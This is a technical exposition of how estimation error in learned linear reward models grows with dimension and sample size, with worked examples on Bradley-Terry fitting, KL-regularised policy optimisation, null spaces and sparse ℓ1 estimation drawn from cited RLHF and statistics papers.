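# Estimation error in high-dimensional reward learning and sensitivity to small reward changes

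## How a reward is learned from comparisons and then optimised

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions, receives a number called a reward for each, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the reward. A programmer can write the reward for a board game in one line, giving one point for a win and nothing for a loss. Nobody can write such a line for a helpful answer or a tidy room, but most people can tell which of two answers they prefer. Reward learning uses these judgments as data to fit a reward model, a function that scores actions or responses. The scores then serve as a training target.

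Like any estimate from a sample, a reward model contains errors, and a system trained on it inherits them. Statisticians have long studied how such errors grow with the number of quantities being estimated. Reward learning adds another difficulty, because the training that follows searches for high scores and may settle on responses whose scores are higher than they should be. Someone may also tamper with the reward or the data used to learn it.

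### The two stages

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) scaled the method up to neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Earlier researchers had mostly worked on small problems, some with rewards built from hand-coded features. In the 2017 experiments, contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the better clip. One network learned a reward from these choices while another learned to earn that reward. The contractors spent between 30 minutes and five hours on a task and judged less than 1% of what the system did.

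*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI later applied the idea to its language model GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT. OpenAI first trained the model to imitate answers written by people, then carried out the two stages. In the first, labellers ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings. In the second, the language model wrote responses to another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifted the language model towards higher-scoring responses. The second stage is called policy training because a system's policy is the rule by which it chooses its responses.

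Lambert (2025) still presents this as the canonical recipe in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, but notes that it has become one part of a longer process. Developers now add other steps, including reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer and they don't need to estimate a reward from preferences.

### Linear rewards and the reward head

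Suppose that d numbers describe a response. These are its features, and the list of them is its feature vector x. A linear reward is a weighted sum of the features:

r(x) = θ·x = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θ_d x_d

Learning the reward then means estimating the d weights in θ. As a toy example with d = 3, suppose the features are correctness, length and politeness, and the true weights are θ = (2, −1, 0.5), so people care most about correctness, dislike length and slightly like politeness. Response a has features (0.8, 0.5, 0.2), so its reward is 1.6 − 0.5 + 0.1 = 1.2. Response b has features (0.3, 0.1, 0.6), so its reward is 0.6 − 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.8.

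A language model's features have no such labels. At every token (a word or part of a word), the network computes a long list of numbers called the hidden state. The last layer's hidden state at the last token depends on the whole prompt and response. To make a reward model, engineers usually replace the layer that predicts the next token with a single linear layer, the reward head, which multiplies this hidden state by a weight vector and returns one number. Lambert gives this as the default design. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) also describes the head as typically a single linear layer, and warns that its input features may encode much that is unrelated to human preference. All eight open reward models examined in *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026), which range from 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, compute their scores this way.

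Such a head has one weight for each entry of the hidden state. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives the number of entries as 768 for the smallest GPT-2, 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for the largest GPT-3.

Some reward models don't fit this description. *OR Else* (2026) uses 8,000 comparisons to train a head with a non-linear middle layer and about one million parameters. *RLBFF* (2025) includes a generative reward model, which writes out its reasoning before it judges Yes or No. The reward is the log-probability of Yes minus that of No. In a standard language model, this difference is also linear in the last hidden state, but here the hidden state depends on the reasoning the model has written.

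A more serious gap is that mathematical work mostly treats the features as fixed. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, make that assumption for simplicity and point out that OpenAI could also train the features of InstructGPT's reward model. Practitioners now often train the features too. *CRISP* (2026), for example, trains the head and the whole network beneath it together. A theorem about linear rewards therefore describes the last layer exactly only while the rest of the network stays fixed.

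### From scores to choices and back

Comparisons contain no scores, only choices, and people do not always choose alike. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the probability of preferring a to b depend on the difference between the two rewards:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The logistic function σ equals one half at t = 0 and approaches one as t grows. Christiano and colleagues compare the reward scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points estimates the probability that one beats the other. In the toy case the difference is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, and σ(0.4) is about 0.60, so about sixty of every hundred people who compare the two responses should choose a.

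Maximum likelihood picks the weights that make the observed choices most probable. In practice, this means minimising the average of −log P(observed choice). If a labeller chooses a, the weights above give a loss of −log 0.60, or 0.51. If the labeller chooses b, the loss is 0.91. A model that scored both responses equally would have a loss of log 2, about 0.69, for either choice.

A single comparison changes the weights in proportion to z, the difference between the two feature vectors, which here is (0.8, 0.5, 0.2) − (0.3, 0.1, 0.6) = (0.5, 0.4, −0.4). When the labeller picks response a, a gradient step of size one adds (1 − 0.60)·z to the weights, which changes them from (2, −1, 0.5) to roughly (2.20, −0.84, 0.34). The predicted probability of choosing a rises from 0.60 to 0.65. The weight on length also rises, from −1 to −0.84, because the preferred response was longer, even though these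 people dislike length. Only comparisons with other values of z can correct this.

When the reward is linear, learning it from comparisons is a logistic regression on feature differences, as the survey by Liu and colleagues notes, and it has the same limits. Adding the same constant to every reward changes no prediction, so comparisons cannot determine where the scale's zero lies. OpenAI shifted InstructGPT's rewards so that the human-written demonstrations averaged zero. There may also be no finite best estimate. If seven labellers out of ten prefer a, the best-fitting difference in reward is log(7/3), about 0.85, but if all ten do, a larger difference always fits better. Zhu and colleagues prevent this by capping the length of the weight vector. Christiano's team instead assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, so that no choice could count as near-certain evidence.

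Human comparisons are noisy. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which is about the rate expected if two people each independently chose the better response with probability 0.84. Comparisons are also not always independent. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, but these are strongly correlated, and when OpenAI shuffled them together and treated them as separate, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data. Counting every pair can therefore overstate the sample size n.

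### Measuring the error

Suppose that maximum likelihood returns the estimate θ̂ = (2.1, −1.2, 0.7) when the true weights are (2, −1, 0.5). The error is (0.1, −0.2, 0.2). Each entry is a coordinate-wise error, the error in one weight. A norm measures the size of the whole error vector, and three norms are in common use.

| Norm | Rule | Value for (0.1, −0.2, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest entry (ℓ∞) | the biggest entry, ignoring signs | 0.2 |
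| Sum of absolute entries (ℓ1) | 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Euclidean length (ℓ2) | √(0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04) | 0.3 |

Different norms give similar values for a vector with three entries, but they can give very different values for one with thousands. Calling a change to a reward with that many entries "small" therefore means little unless the norm is specified.

None of the three takes account of which comparisons people actually made. Data-weighted error does. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, define it, under the name of empirical error, as the average squared mistake in predicted reward differences over the n pairs in the data:

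(1/n) · Σᵢ ((θ̂ − θ)·zᵢ)²

For the pair a and b, the estimate puts the difference at 0.29 instead of 0.4, so the mistake is 0.05 − 0.08 − 0.08 = −0.11, and its square is 0.0121. In a second pair, one response is both longer and politer than the other, and the feature vectors differ by (0, 1, 1). The mistake there is −0.2 + 0.2 = 0. The data-weighted error over the two pairs is about 0.006. If every pair in the data were like the second, this error would be exactly zero, even though all three weights are wrong.

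Theorists like this measure because the error rates they can prove for it do not depend on how the pairs are distributed, which is the reason Yao and colleagues give for using it. However, a low value is evidence of accuracy only for responses like those in the data. Most of the responses compared for InstructGPT came from the model before reinforcement learning, and the purpose of reinforcement learning is to change what the model writes.

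### Optimising the learned reward

The final measure of the trained system is how well it does by the true reward. Zhu and colleagues consider the simplest policy, the greedy one, which picks the response with the highest estimated reward for each prompt. Its regret is the true reward of the best response minus that of the response it picks, averaged over prompts.

We can add to the toy case a response c with features (0.3, 0, 0.9), which is short, very polite and mostly wrong. Its true reward is 0.6 + 0.45 = 1.05, below the 1.2 of response a. But θ̂ gives too much weight to politeness, so c's estimated reward is 1.26, against 1.22 for a and 0.93 for b. The greedy policy therefore picks c, and its regret is 1.2 − 1.05 = 0.15. The estimate still ranks a above b, so a test on that pair alone would not have detected the error.

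Developers of language models seldom optimise so bluntly. They start from a reference policy, usually the model after its imitation round, and charge the new policy for moving away from it. The charge is β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over responses y that the new policy π produces. The objective is the expected reward minus this charge. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives the policy that maximises it:

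π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here Z is the sum of the numerators over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to one. For a given prompt, the objective equals β·log Z minus β times the KL divergence between π and the policy in the formula. The first term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so the policy in the formula maximises the objective. This holds for any reward function, accurate or not, provided that the policy can take any form. A network trained in practice only approximates the formula. The same paper also inverts the formula to train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, but this method still relies on the Bradley-Terry assumption.

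The parameter β controls how far the reward can move the policy from the reference policy. In this example, the reference policy gives a, b and c probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and we apply the formula using the estimated rewards. Regret is the average true reward from always choosing a, minus the policy's average true reward.

| Policy | P(a) | P(b) | P(c) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.175 |
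| β = 1 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.150 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.046 |
| β = 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.92 | 0.137 |
| Greedy | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.150 |

At β = 0.1, the policy benefits from what the estimate gets right, mainly that b is poor. At β = 0.01, it puts nearly all its probability on the response that the estimate rates too highly.

Unlike the toy case, which had three weights and an assumed error, a reward head has thousands of weights, and its error comes from a limited number of noisy choices. The first question is how wrong the estimate is when d is large. The second is how far a small change in the reward can move what the system does, and whether it matters if the change was accidental or deliberate. In the toy case, the estimate misjudges the gap between c and a by 0.19. By the formula above, this multiplies the odds of c against a by exp(0.19/β), which is 1.2 when β = 1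 and about 180 million when β = 0.01.

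## How small errors in many coordinates add up

An estimate can get each of a reward head's weights nearly right while getting their overall direction badly wrong. Suppose that each of the d estimated weights misses its true value by an independent random amount eⱼ, with mean zero and standard deviation s. The squared length of the error vector is the sum of the squared entries, and each entry contributes s² on average:

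E‖θ̂ − θ‖² = E(e₁² + e₂² + … + e_d²) = d·s²

The error vector therefore has a length of about s√d. Positive and negative errors don't cancel, because the length depends on their squares. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the length varies by only about 0.7s from one data set to the next, however large d is.

The table below takes true weights with a Euclidean length of 1 and sets s = 0.01.

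| Number of weights d | Length of the error | Angle between true and estimated weights | Random pairs ranked wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 5.7° | 3% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 45° | 25% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 84° | 47% |

The part of the error along θ is a single random number of size s, or 0.01 in every row, so nearly all of the error is perpendicular to θ. The true weights and the error therefore form the short sides of a right triangle, with the estimate as the long side, and the tangent of the angle between the true weights and the estimate is the length of the error. The last column assumes that the feature difference between two responses is equally likely to point in any direction. The true and estimated rewards then disagree about which response is better with a probability equal to the angle divided by 180°. With a million weights, the estimate ranks pairs barely better than chance,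 even though the typical error in each weight is only 0.01 and the largest is about 0.05.

The example keeps the length of θ at 1 while d grows, so the typical true weight shrinks from 0.1 to 0.01 to 0.001 while the errors stay the same size. If every true weight were 0.1 at every d, the length of θ would grow as √d, just as the length of the error vector does, and the angle would stay at 5.7°. A constant length is usually the better assumption for comparison data. When features vary independently and on a unit scale, the length of θ is the typical size of a reward difference, which determines how consistently people choose in the Bradley-Terry model. Describing the same responses with a hundred times as many features does not make people more consistent, so the length of θ should not grow with d.

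### Where the error in each weight comes from

The simplest case is one in which people give numerical scores. Each observation is yᵢ = θ·zᵢ plus noise with standard deviation σ, where zᵢ is again the feature difference between two responses. In a balanced design, every entry of zᵢ is +1 or −1, and no feature is correlated with any other across the data. The estimate of the weight θⱼ is then the average of yᵢ·zᵢⱼ. The contributions of the other weights cancel, which leaves θⱼ plus an average of n noise terms. This gives

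s = σ/√n and E‖θ̂ − θ‖² = dσ²/n

Every observation carries information about every weight, so s does not depend on d. Halving the length of the error requires four times as much data, and keeping it constant as d grows requires data in proportion to d. A balanced design exists only when n is at least d.

A choice between two responses carries less information than a score. When the responses are nearly equal in reward, a Bradley-Terry choice is about as informative as a score with σ = 2, because the slope of the logistic curve at zero is 1/4, which equals 1/σ² when σ = 2. So s is about 2/√n. With 10,000 weights and 40,000 comparisons, s is 0.01, and the estimate is about 45° from the truth, as in the middle row of the table. This calculation uses a large-sample approximation, which underestimates the error when n is only a few times d.

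### The d/n rate for comparisons

A better estimator cannot remove this growth with d unless it assumes something more about the weights. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, proved this for d items, such as chess players or search results, each with an unknown quality score. In their setting, zᵢ has +1 for one item, −1 for another and zeros elsewhere. They showed that maximum likelihood has an expected data-weighted error of at most a constant times σ²d/n, and that for any estimator there are true scores on which the error is at least a smaller constant times σ²d/n. The minimax rate, which is the smallest worst-case error that any estimator can guarantee, is therefore d/n. Collecting numerical scores or asking people to pick the best of a few items instead of two changes only the constant.

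Reward heads need a version for arbitrary feature vectors, which Zhu and colleagues supplied. Leaving aside a regularisation term, their bound on the data-weighted error of maximum likelihood is

C · (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n)

with probability at least 1 − δ, where C is a constant and γ depends on the size of the rewards. For a head with 4,096 weights, reducing the chance of failure to one in a million adds only 14 to the 4,096 in the numerator. For the matching lower bound, they point to the argument of Shah and colleagues. Yao and colleagues cite both papers for the d/n rate, which they improve to k·log(d/k)/n when only k of the weights are nonzero.

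With 4,096 weights and 33,000 independent comparisons, d/n is about 0.12. Multiplying by the factor of four for nearly even choices gives a data-weighted error of about 0.5, so a typical mistake in a predicted reward difference is about 0.7 (the square root of 0.5). A true difference of 0.7 would lead 67% of people to prefer the better response. Real heads may do better, because training usually includes some regularisation and hidden states may vary mainly in a few directions. The lower bound that Yao and colleagues prove for sparse weights depends on the number of directions in which the data vary, which can be much smaller than d.

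The rate rests on several assumptions. The reward must be linear in known, fixed features, people must choose independently, and their choice probabilities must follow a known curve such as Bradley-Terry. The weights must also have a known bound. Shah and colleagues show that without one, the worst-case error is infinite, because nearly certain choices reveal little about how large a reward difference is. In the bound of Zhu and colleagues, this difficulty appears in γ, the slope of the logistic curve at L·B, where L is the largest length of a feature vector and B the largest length of the weight vector:

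γ = 1 / (2 + e^(LB) + e^(−LB))

The factor 1/γ² is about 26 when LB = 1, about 22,600 when LB = 5 and about 485 million when LB = 10. A hundred features of size one give L = 10, so the bound grows in proportion to d only if the features are scaled to keep L constant. These factors come from a worst-case proof, and ordinary errors are much smaller than the bound.

The data-weighted measure can miss error in the weights, and how much it misses depends on which pairs people compare. Shah and colleagues find that even with the best choice of pairs, the squared Euclidean error is of order d²/n, because each comparison gives information about only two of the d scores. In their simulations with randomly chosen pairs, the error fell in proportion to 1/n, and when it was divided by d², the results for different values of d lay on the same curve.

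A poor choice of pairs makes the error larger still. Suppose 100 items form a chain and we have 10,000 numerical scores, all for differences between neighbours. Estimating the difference between the first and last items means adding up 99 estimated gaps and their errors, which gives a variance of 0.98σ². If the scores cover all pairs evenly, the variance is 0.0099σ², which is 99 times smaller. The data-weighted error is 0.0099σ² in both designs, because the chain's data contain only neighbouring pairs and the measure therefore leaves out long-range differences. For comparisons along a chain, Shah and colleagues prove that the worst-case squared Euclidean error is at least of order d³/n.

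### How the norm of the weights changes the cost of dimension

Under a different restriction on the weights, the error barely depends on dimension. Two results on apprenticeship learning show where the dependence comes from. In apprenticeship learning, a system watches an expert and tries to do as well as the expert under an unknown linear reward. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) introduced the approach. The system estimates μ, the list of average feature totals that the expert's behaviour produces, instead of estimating the weights from comparisons, because the expert's expected reward is θ·μ.

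Suppose the system sees m independent demonstrations and each feature's total over one demonstration lies between 0 and 1. For any single feature, the probability that the observed average differs from the true average by more than t is at most 2·exp(−2mt²). This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded quantities.

The next step covers all d features. The probability that at least one average misses by more than t is no greater than the sum of the separate probabilities, or 2d·exp(−2mt²). Statisticians call this a union bound. Setting it equal to δ and solving for m gives

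m = ln(2d/δ) / (2t²)

So far, the dimension appears only inside a logarithm. The last step converts the result into Euclidean length. If no entry of the error exceeds t, its length is at most t√d, so keeping the length below ε requires t = ε/√d. Substituting this gives

m = d · ln(2d/δ) / (2ε²)

The factor of d comes entirely from this conversion, which repeats the s√d calculation. Abbeel and Ng's published bound has the same form, with extra constants for discounting future rewards and for dividing ε between two sources of error. If the weight vector has Euclidean length of at most 1, the error in the expert's estimated reward, θ·(μ̂ − μ), is also at most ε.

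Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, require the weights to be non-negative and to sum to 1. The error in the expert's reward is then a weighted average of the errors in the individual features, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. We can therefore set t = ε without converting to Euclidean length, and the required number of demonstrations is ln(2d/δ)/(2ε²). The same reasoning works for weights of either sign if their absolute values sum to at most 1.

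The next table gives the number of demonstrations that these formulas require for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05.

| d | Absolute sum of weights at most 1 | Euclidean length of weights at most 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 415 | 41,500 |
| 10,000 | 645 | 6.4 million |
| 1,000,000 | 875 | 875 million |

The two columns have the same demonstrations and the same errors in the feature averages, and differ only in the set of possible rewards. With 10,000 features, a weight vector of Euclidean length 1 can give every feature a weight of size 0.01, so the absolute values of the weights sum to 100. If every feature error has size t and the same sign as its weight, the error in the reward is 100t. If that sum of absolute values were limited to 1, each weight would shrink to size 0.0001 and the error in the reward would be t.

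Abbeel and Ng also assumed that the absolute values of the true weights sum to at most 1. However, their algorithm stops when it has matched the expert's feature averages to within a Euclidean distance, which requires more accuracy than is necessary for such rewards. Syed and Schapire's algorithm instead treats the problem as a game against the worst reward in the permitted set.

The figures in the right-hand column are also higher than necessary. Adding the variances directly shows that the expected squared length of the error is at most d/(4m). Twenty-five demonstrations per feature are therefore enough for a typical error of 0.1, or 250,000 demonstrations for 10,000 features instead of 6.4 million. The number still grows in proportion to d when the features vary independently and on the same scale. If the whole vector of feature totals has a length of at most 1, the expected squared error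 is at most 1/m, which does not depend on d. The scaling of the features therefore matters as well as the norm of the weights.

A limit on the sum of the absolute weights makes sense when each feature has its own meaning. *Comparison-based Active Preference Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization* (Oh, Lee and Ok, 2024) describes a user by non-negative weights that sum to 1, for example on harmlessness, helpfulness and humour. With a hidden state, however, engineers could rotate the coordinates without changing any reward. A rotation preserves Euclidean length but can turn a single weight of 1 into 10,000 weights of 0.01, which raises the absolute sum from 1 to 100. An ordinary reward head has no limit on this sum.

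### Errors that more data do not remove

The errors so far shrink as n grows because they are independent and have mean zero. Suppose each weight also has a fixed error of size b. The expected squared length of the total error is then d·(σ²/n + b²). With d = 10,000, σ = 1 and b = 0.001, the length is about 1 at n = 10,000 and 0.14 at n = 1,000,000. More data cannot bring it below 0.1, because these fixed errors, though too small to notice in any one weight, add up by the √d rule to an error of length b√d.

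Badly measured features can cause such a bias even when the measurement errors are random. Suppose two features vary independently with variance 1 and have true weights of 1 each. The learner records the first exactly but the second with added noise of variance 1. Half of the variation in the recorded second feature is then noise that has no effect on people's judgments. If the data are numerical scores, the estimated weight on the second feature converges to 0.5 instead of 1. The estimated weight vector then converges to a direction about 18° from the true one, and collecting more scores doesn't remove this error.

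*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) studies one way this could happen in practice. A system talking to a user observes text and clicks but not the user's goals. It can assign probabilities to the possible hidden states, which together form a belief, and average the features over those states. If its model of the user is wrong, its beliefs and features will be wrong too. The paper's bound on the error in the weights is the sum of a statistical term of order √(d/n), a term for the error in the beliefs, and a regularisation term that also depends on the belief error. More comparisons directly reduce only the statistical term.

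The simulation for this part of the theory used only five features, so high dimension cannot explain the result. Simulated people chose according to the correct features, while the learner fitted its weights to features with a belief error of a fixed size, from 0.05 to 0.30. The number of comparisons ranged from 10 to 50,000, with 100 runs at each setting. The median error fell with more comparisons, but even large numbers of them did not remove the effect of the belief error.

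The size of this effect is harder to judge because the main results use a norm that counts mistakes more heavily when the belief error is larger. The same mistake in the weights can count up to 2.7 times as much at a belief error of 0.30 as at 0.05. Under the ordinary Euclidean norm, larger belief errors still tended to produce worse estimates, but not at every sample size. The theoretical bound is too loose to help. With the simulation's settings and a belief error of 0.05, it stays above 7.9 for any number of comparisons, while the limits on the weights and features already keep the actual error below 4.

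A wrong assumption about how people choose can also leave a persistent error. Oh and colleagues prove that the usual Bayesian update is not guaranteed to converge to a user's true weights when comparisons are chosen at random. The update assumes a particular steepness for the logistic curve, which represents how consistently the user chooses. A wrong steepness only rescales weights that can take any size, leaving the ranking of responses unchanged, but it changes the direction of weights that must sum to 1 because they cannot rescale.

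For example, suppose the true weights on two attributes are 0.6 and 0.4, and the user is twice as consistent as the update assumes. If the reward differences are small and both attributes vary equally, the best-fitting weights are 0.7 and 0.3, however many comparisons the user makes. Oh and colleagues avoid this bias by replacing the curve with a step and allowing for some mistaken answers. They prove that the estimate then converges if each new comparison splits the remaining possibilities roughly in half.

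## Learning a reward with fewer samples than dimensions

When there are fewer comparisons than weights, some combinations of the weights have no effect on any prediction about the data, so even perfectly accurate answers cannot determine them. These combinations form the null space of the data, where the learned reward depends on the fitting method rather than on people's answers.

### Two comparisons and three weights

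Take the toy reward again, with true weights θ = (2, −1, 0.5) on correctness, length and politeness. Suppose that people compare two pairs of responses and report the exact reward difference each time, without noise. The feature differences are (0.5, 0.4, −0.4) and (0, 1, 1), so the reported differences are 0.4 and −0.5. Weights w fit these answers if

0.5w₁ + 0.4w₂ − 0.4w₃ = 0.4 and w₂ + w₃ = −0.5

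Two equations cannot determine three unknowns. Adding any multiple of v = (1.6, −1, 1) to a solution leaves both left-hand sides unchanged, so the result is also a solution. These multiples of v make up the null space. The true weights fit both equations, but so do (0.4, 0, −0.5) and (3.6, −2, 1.5).

The fitting method then determines which solution we get. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) shows that gradient descent on the squared error, started from zero, converges to the minimum-norm solution, which is the one with the smallest Euclidean length. Each step adds a combination of the observed feature differences to the weights. These differences are perpendicular to v, so the weights never acquire a component along v.

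Here the minimum-norm solution is about (0.35, 0.03, −0.53). It reproduces both answers exactly but has the wrong sign on length and politeness. If two responses differ only in politeness, it scores the ruder one higher. If training starts from random weights instead, it doesn't change their component along v, so two runs on the same data can end with different rewards.

### The error of the minimum-norm solution

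Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, worked out the expected error of this solution for noisy numerical scores. They assume isotropic features, which vary independently and on the same scale, here with a normal distribution and variance 1. Leaving out the noise in any new score, the expected squared error E‖θ̂ − θ‖² is

σ²d / (n − d − 1) when d is at most n − 2

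(1 − n/d)·‖θ‖² + σ²n / (d − n − 1) when d is at least n + 2

It is infinite between these ranges. For isotropic features, it also equals the expected squared error in the predicted reward difference for a new pair. The table uses n = 1,000 scores, noise with σ = 1 and a true weight vector of length 1.

| Number of weights d | Error from the unmeasured part of θ | Error from noise | Total | Random pairs ranked wrongly |
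|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 10% |
| 900 | 0 | 9.09 | 9.09 | 40% |
| 2,000 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 1.01 | 43% |

The estimates in the last three rows have a squared error above 1, which is the error from setting every weight to zero, but they still rank pairs somewhat better than chance. The last column is calculated from the typical angle between θ and the estimate, as in the previous section.

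The case d = n = 1 shows why the error from noise peaks near d = n. The estimate is the score divided by the feature difference z, so its error is the noise divided by z, and a z close to zero turns a little noise into a large error in the estimated weight. If z is normally distributed, values near zero are common enough to make the expected squared error infinite. When there are many features and d is close to n, the data nearly always vary very little in some direction, and dividing by that small variation inflates the noise there.

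When d is much larger than n, the feature differences of different pairs are almost perpendicular, and each has a squared length of about d. Fitting a noise term εᵢ then requires changing the weights by a vector of squared length only εᵢ²/d. Over all n scores, these squared lengths add up to about nσ²/d, which shrinks as d grows.

The unmeasured part behaves in the opposite way. The n feature differences span only n of the d dimensions, and by symmetry a random subspace of this size contains on average a fraction n/d of the squared length of θ. The minimum-norm solution has no component outside that subspace. With 10,000 weights and 1,000 scores, on average 90% of the squared length of θ lies in the null space, where more careful scoring hardly helps. If σ falls from 1 to 0.2, the four totals become 0.004, 0.36, 0.54 and 0.90.

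Hastie and colleagues derive matching formulas for large n and d without assuming that the features are normal. Their limits for the ratios in the table are 0.11, 9.00, 1.50 and 1.01. They also show that with isotropic features, a well-chosen ridge penalty, proportional to the squared length of the weights, always does better than the minimum-norm solution. With σ = 1 and the best penalty, the large-sample totals are 0.10, 0.59, 0.78 and 0.95. The penalty removes the peak at d = n but cannot recover the unmeasured part.

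Statisticians call the second fall in error, beyond d = n, double descent, and some use it to explain why very large networks predict well. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns that the formula describes an isotropic linear model with one estimator. Even in that model, error is lowest when d is smaller than n if the model includes every relevant feature.

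### Why the weights can diverge when people only choose

Maximum likelihood can also fail when choice data are separable, meaning that some weight vector gives the preferred response the higher reward in every pair. Doubling such weights raises the predicted probability of every observed choice, so no finite weights maximise the likelihood. The same problem arose earlier when ten labellers all agreed about one pair, and in high dimensions it can affect a whole data set.

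If the feature differences are linearly independent, which is typical when d is at least n, the data are always separable, because some choice of reward weights gives every preferred response a lead of exactly 1. The same problem can occur when n is well above d. In *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, Candès and Sur (2018) cite an older result by Thomas Cover that if choices are coin flips unrelated to the features, large samples are almost certainly separable when n is below 2d.

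Candès and Sur extended this to choices that follow the logistic curve, with normally distributed features. The threshold for d/n falls as people become more consistent. By their formula, it is about 0.44 when reward differences have a standard deviation of 1 and people pick the better response 67% of the time, and about 0.27 when the standard deviation is 3 and they pick it 84% of the time. A head with 4,096 weights would therefore need at least about 9,300 comparisons in the first case and 15,000 in the second to have a finite maximum-likelihood estimate. In simulations with n = 4,000, the change from finite to diverging weights was as sharp as the formula predicts. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) proves that a similar threshold exists for a wider family of feature distributions and choice curves.

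With fewer samples than dimensions, the length of the fitted weights depends on a cap, a penalty or when training stops. Multiplying all the weights by ten doesn't change how the reward model ranks responses, so its ranking accuracy stays the same. But policy training changes, because the larger weights have the same effect as dividing β by ten in exp(r/β).

### Why data-weighted error can look good

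For numerical scores, the minimum-norm solution has an expected data-weighted error of σ² times the rank of the data, divided by n. The rank is the number of independent directions in which the feature differences vary. The rank cannot exceed n, so the expected error cannot exceed σ², however large d is. With n = 1,000 and σ = 0.2, the data-weighted error is 0.04 at both d = 2,000 and d = 10,000, while the errors on new pairs are 0.54 and 0.90. In the example with two comparisons, the data-weighted error is zero.

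Features that never vary in the data add weights that nobody has measured, but they don't change the rank. Adding them therefore raises neither this error nor the lower bound that Yao and colleagues prove for sparse rewards.

A test on new pairs will reveal the problem if the features vary in every direction and the null space exists only because n is too small. The new pairs will then vary in the unmeasured directions too, and the test will show the error of 0.90. But if every response came from one source whose responses never vary in some directions, held-out pairs from that source won't vary in those directions either, and the test will miss the error there.

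### Rewards with few nonzero weights

The data cannot determine the part of θ in the null space, so learning θ from the same data requires an assumption about the weights or the features. Yao and colleagues assume that θ is k-sparse, meaning that at most k of its d weights are nonzero, though which ones is not known in advance. For instance, a person choosing a smartphone may care about its price, camera and interface and ignore most of its other attributes.

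When the reward depends on only k of the d features, the minimax rate for data-weighted error falls from d/n to k·log(d/k)/n. The logarithm appears because the relevant features must be found, and the number of ways to choose k features out of d has a logarithm of roughly k·log(d/k). With d = 10,000 and k = 20, k·log(d/k) is about 124, so up to constant factors the sparse problem needs about eighty times fewer comparisons. An estimator that tries every set of k features achieves this rate, but it is rarely practical because even d = 100 and k = 5 give 75 million sets.

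The practical alternative is the ℓ1 estimator, which adds λ times the sum of the absolute weights to the loss. A weight moves away from zero only if it improves the fit by more than λ per unit. A useless feature can appear to improve the fit by chance, typically by an amount of order 1/√n, and the largest such improvement among d useless features is about √(log d / n). Yao and colleagues therefore make λ proportional to √(log d / n), which doesn't require knowing k.

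With this penalty, the data-weighted error is provably of order √(k·log d / n) when the features and weights are bounded and people choose according to a curve such as Bradley-Terry. The error bound improves to k·log d / n, close to the best possible rate, under a restricted eigenvalue condition. This condition requires the average of (u·zᵢ)² over the data to be at least half of ‖u‖² for every vector u in which k or fewer features account for at least a quarter of the sum of absolute values.

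The null space therefore contains no such vector. The condition fails if two features always change by the same amount in the data, because raising one weight and lowering the other equally changes no prediction. When the condition holds, the Euclidean error also has a bound of the same order, so a sparse estimate can be accurate in every direction even when d exceeds n.

The constants in this theorem grow exponentially with L, the largest length of a feature difference, as they do in the bound of Zhu and colleagues. The proof treats L as fixed, but L must grow with the dimension d. Applied to single features, the condition requires each one to have a mean square of at least one half, so L must be at least √(d/2), or 32 when d = 2,048. Actual reward differences can stay moderate when few weights are nonzero, so a finer proof might avoid the exponential growth.

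In their synthetic test, Yao and colleagues used 100 features and gave nonzero weights to k of them at random. Simulated people made choices according to the Bradley-Terry model. Over 20 repetitions, the ℓ1 estimator had a lower data-weighted error than maximum likelihood, and its advantage was clearest when few weights were nonzero or comparisons were scarce. In a separate search, the best penalty λ fell roughly as 1/√n, as the theory predicts.

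They then trained a reward head with 2,048 weights on the frozen language model Llama-3.2-1B, using two public preference data sets. They set λ to 0.5/√n without tuning it and ran five trials at each sample size. The penalty improved test accuracy by at least 3%. On one data set, the estimator kept about 92 weights (4.5%) with 800 comparisons and about 154 (7.5%) with 3,200.

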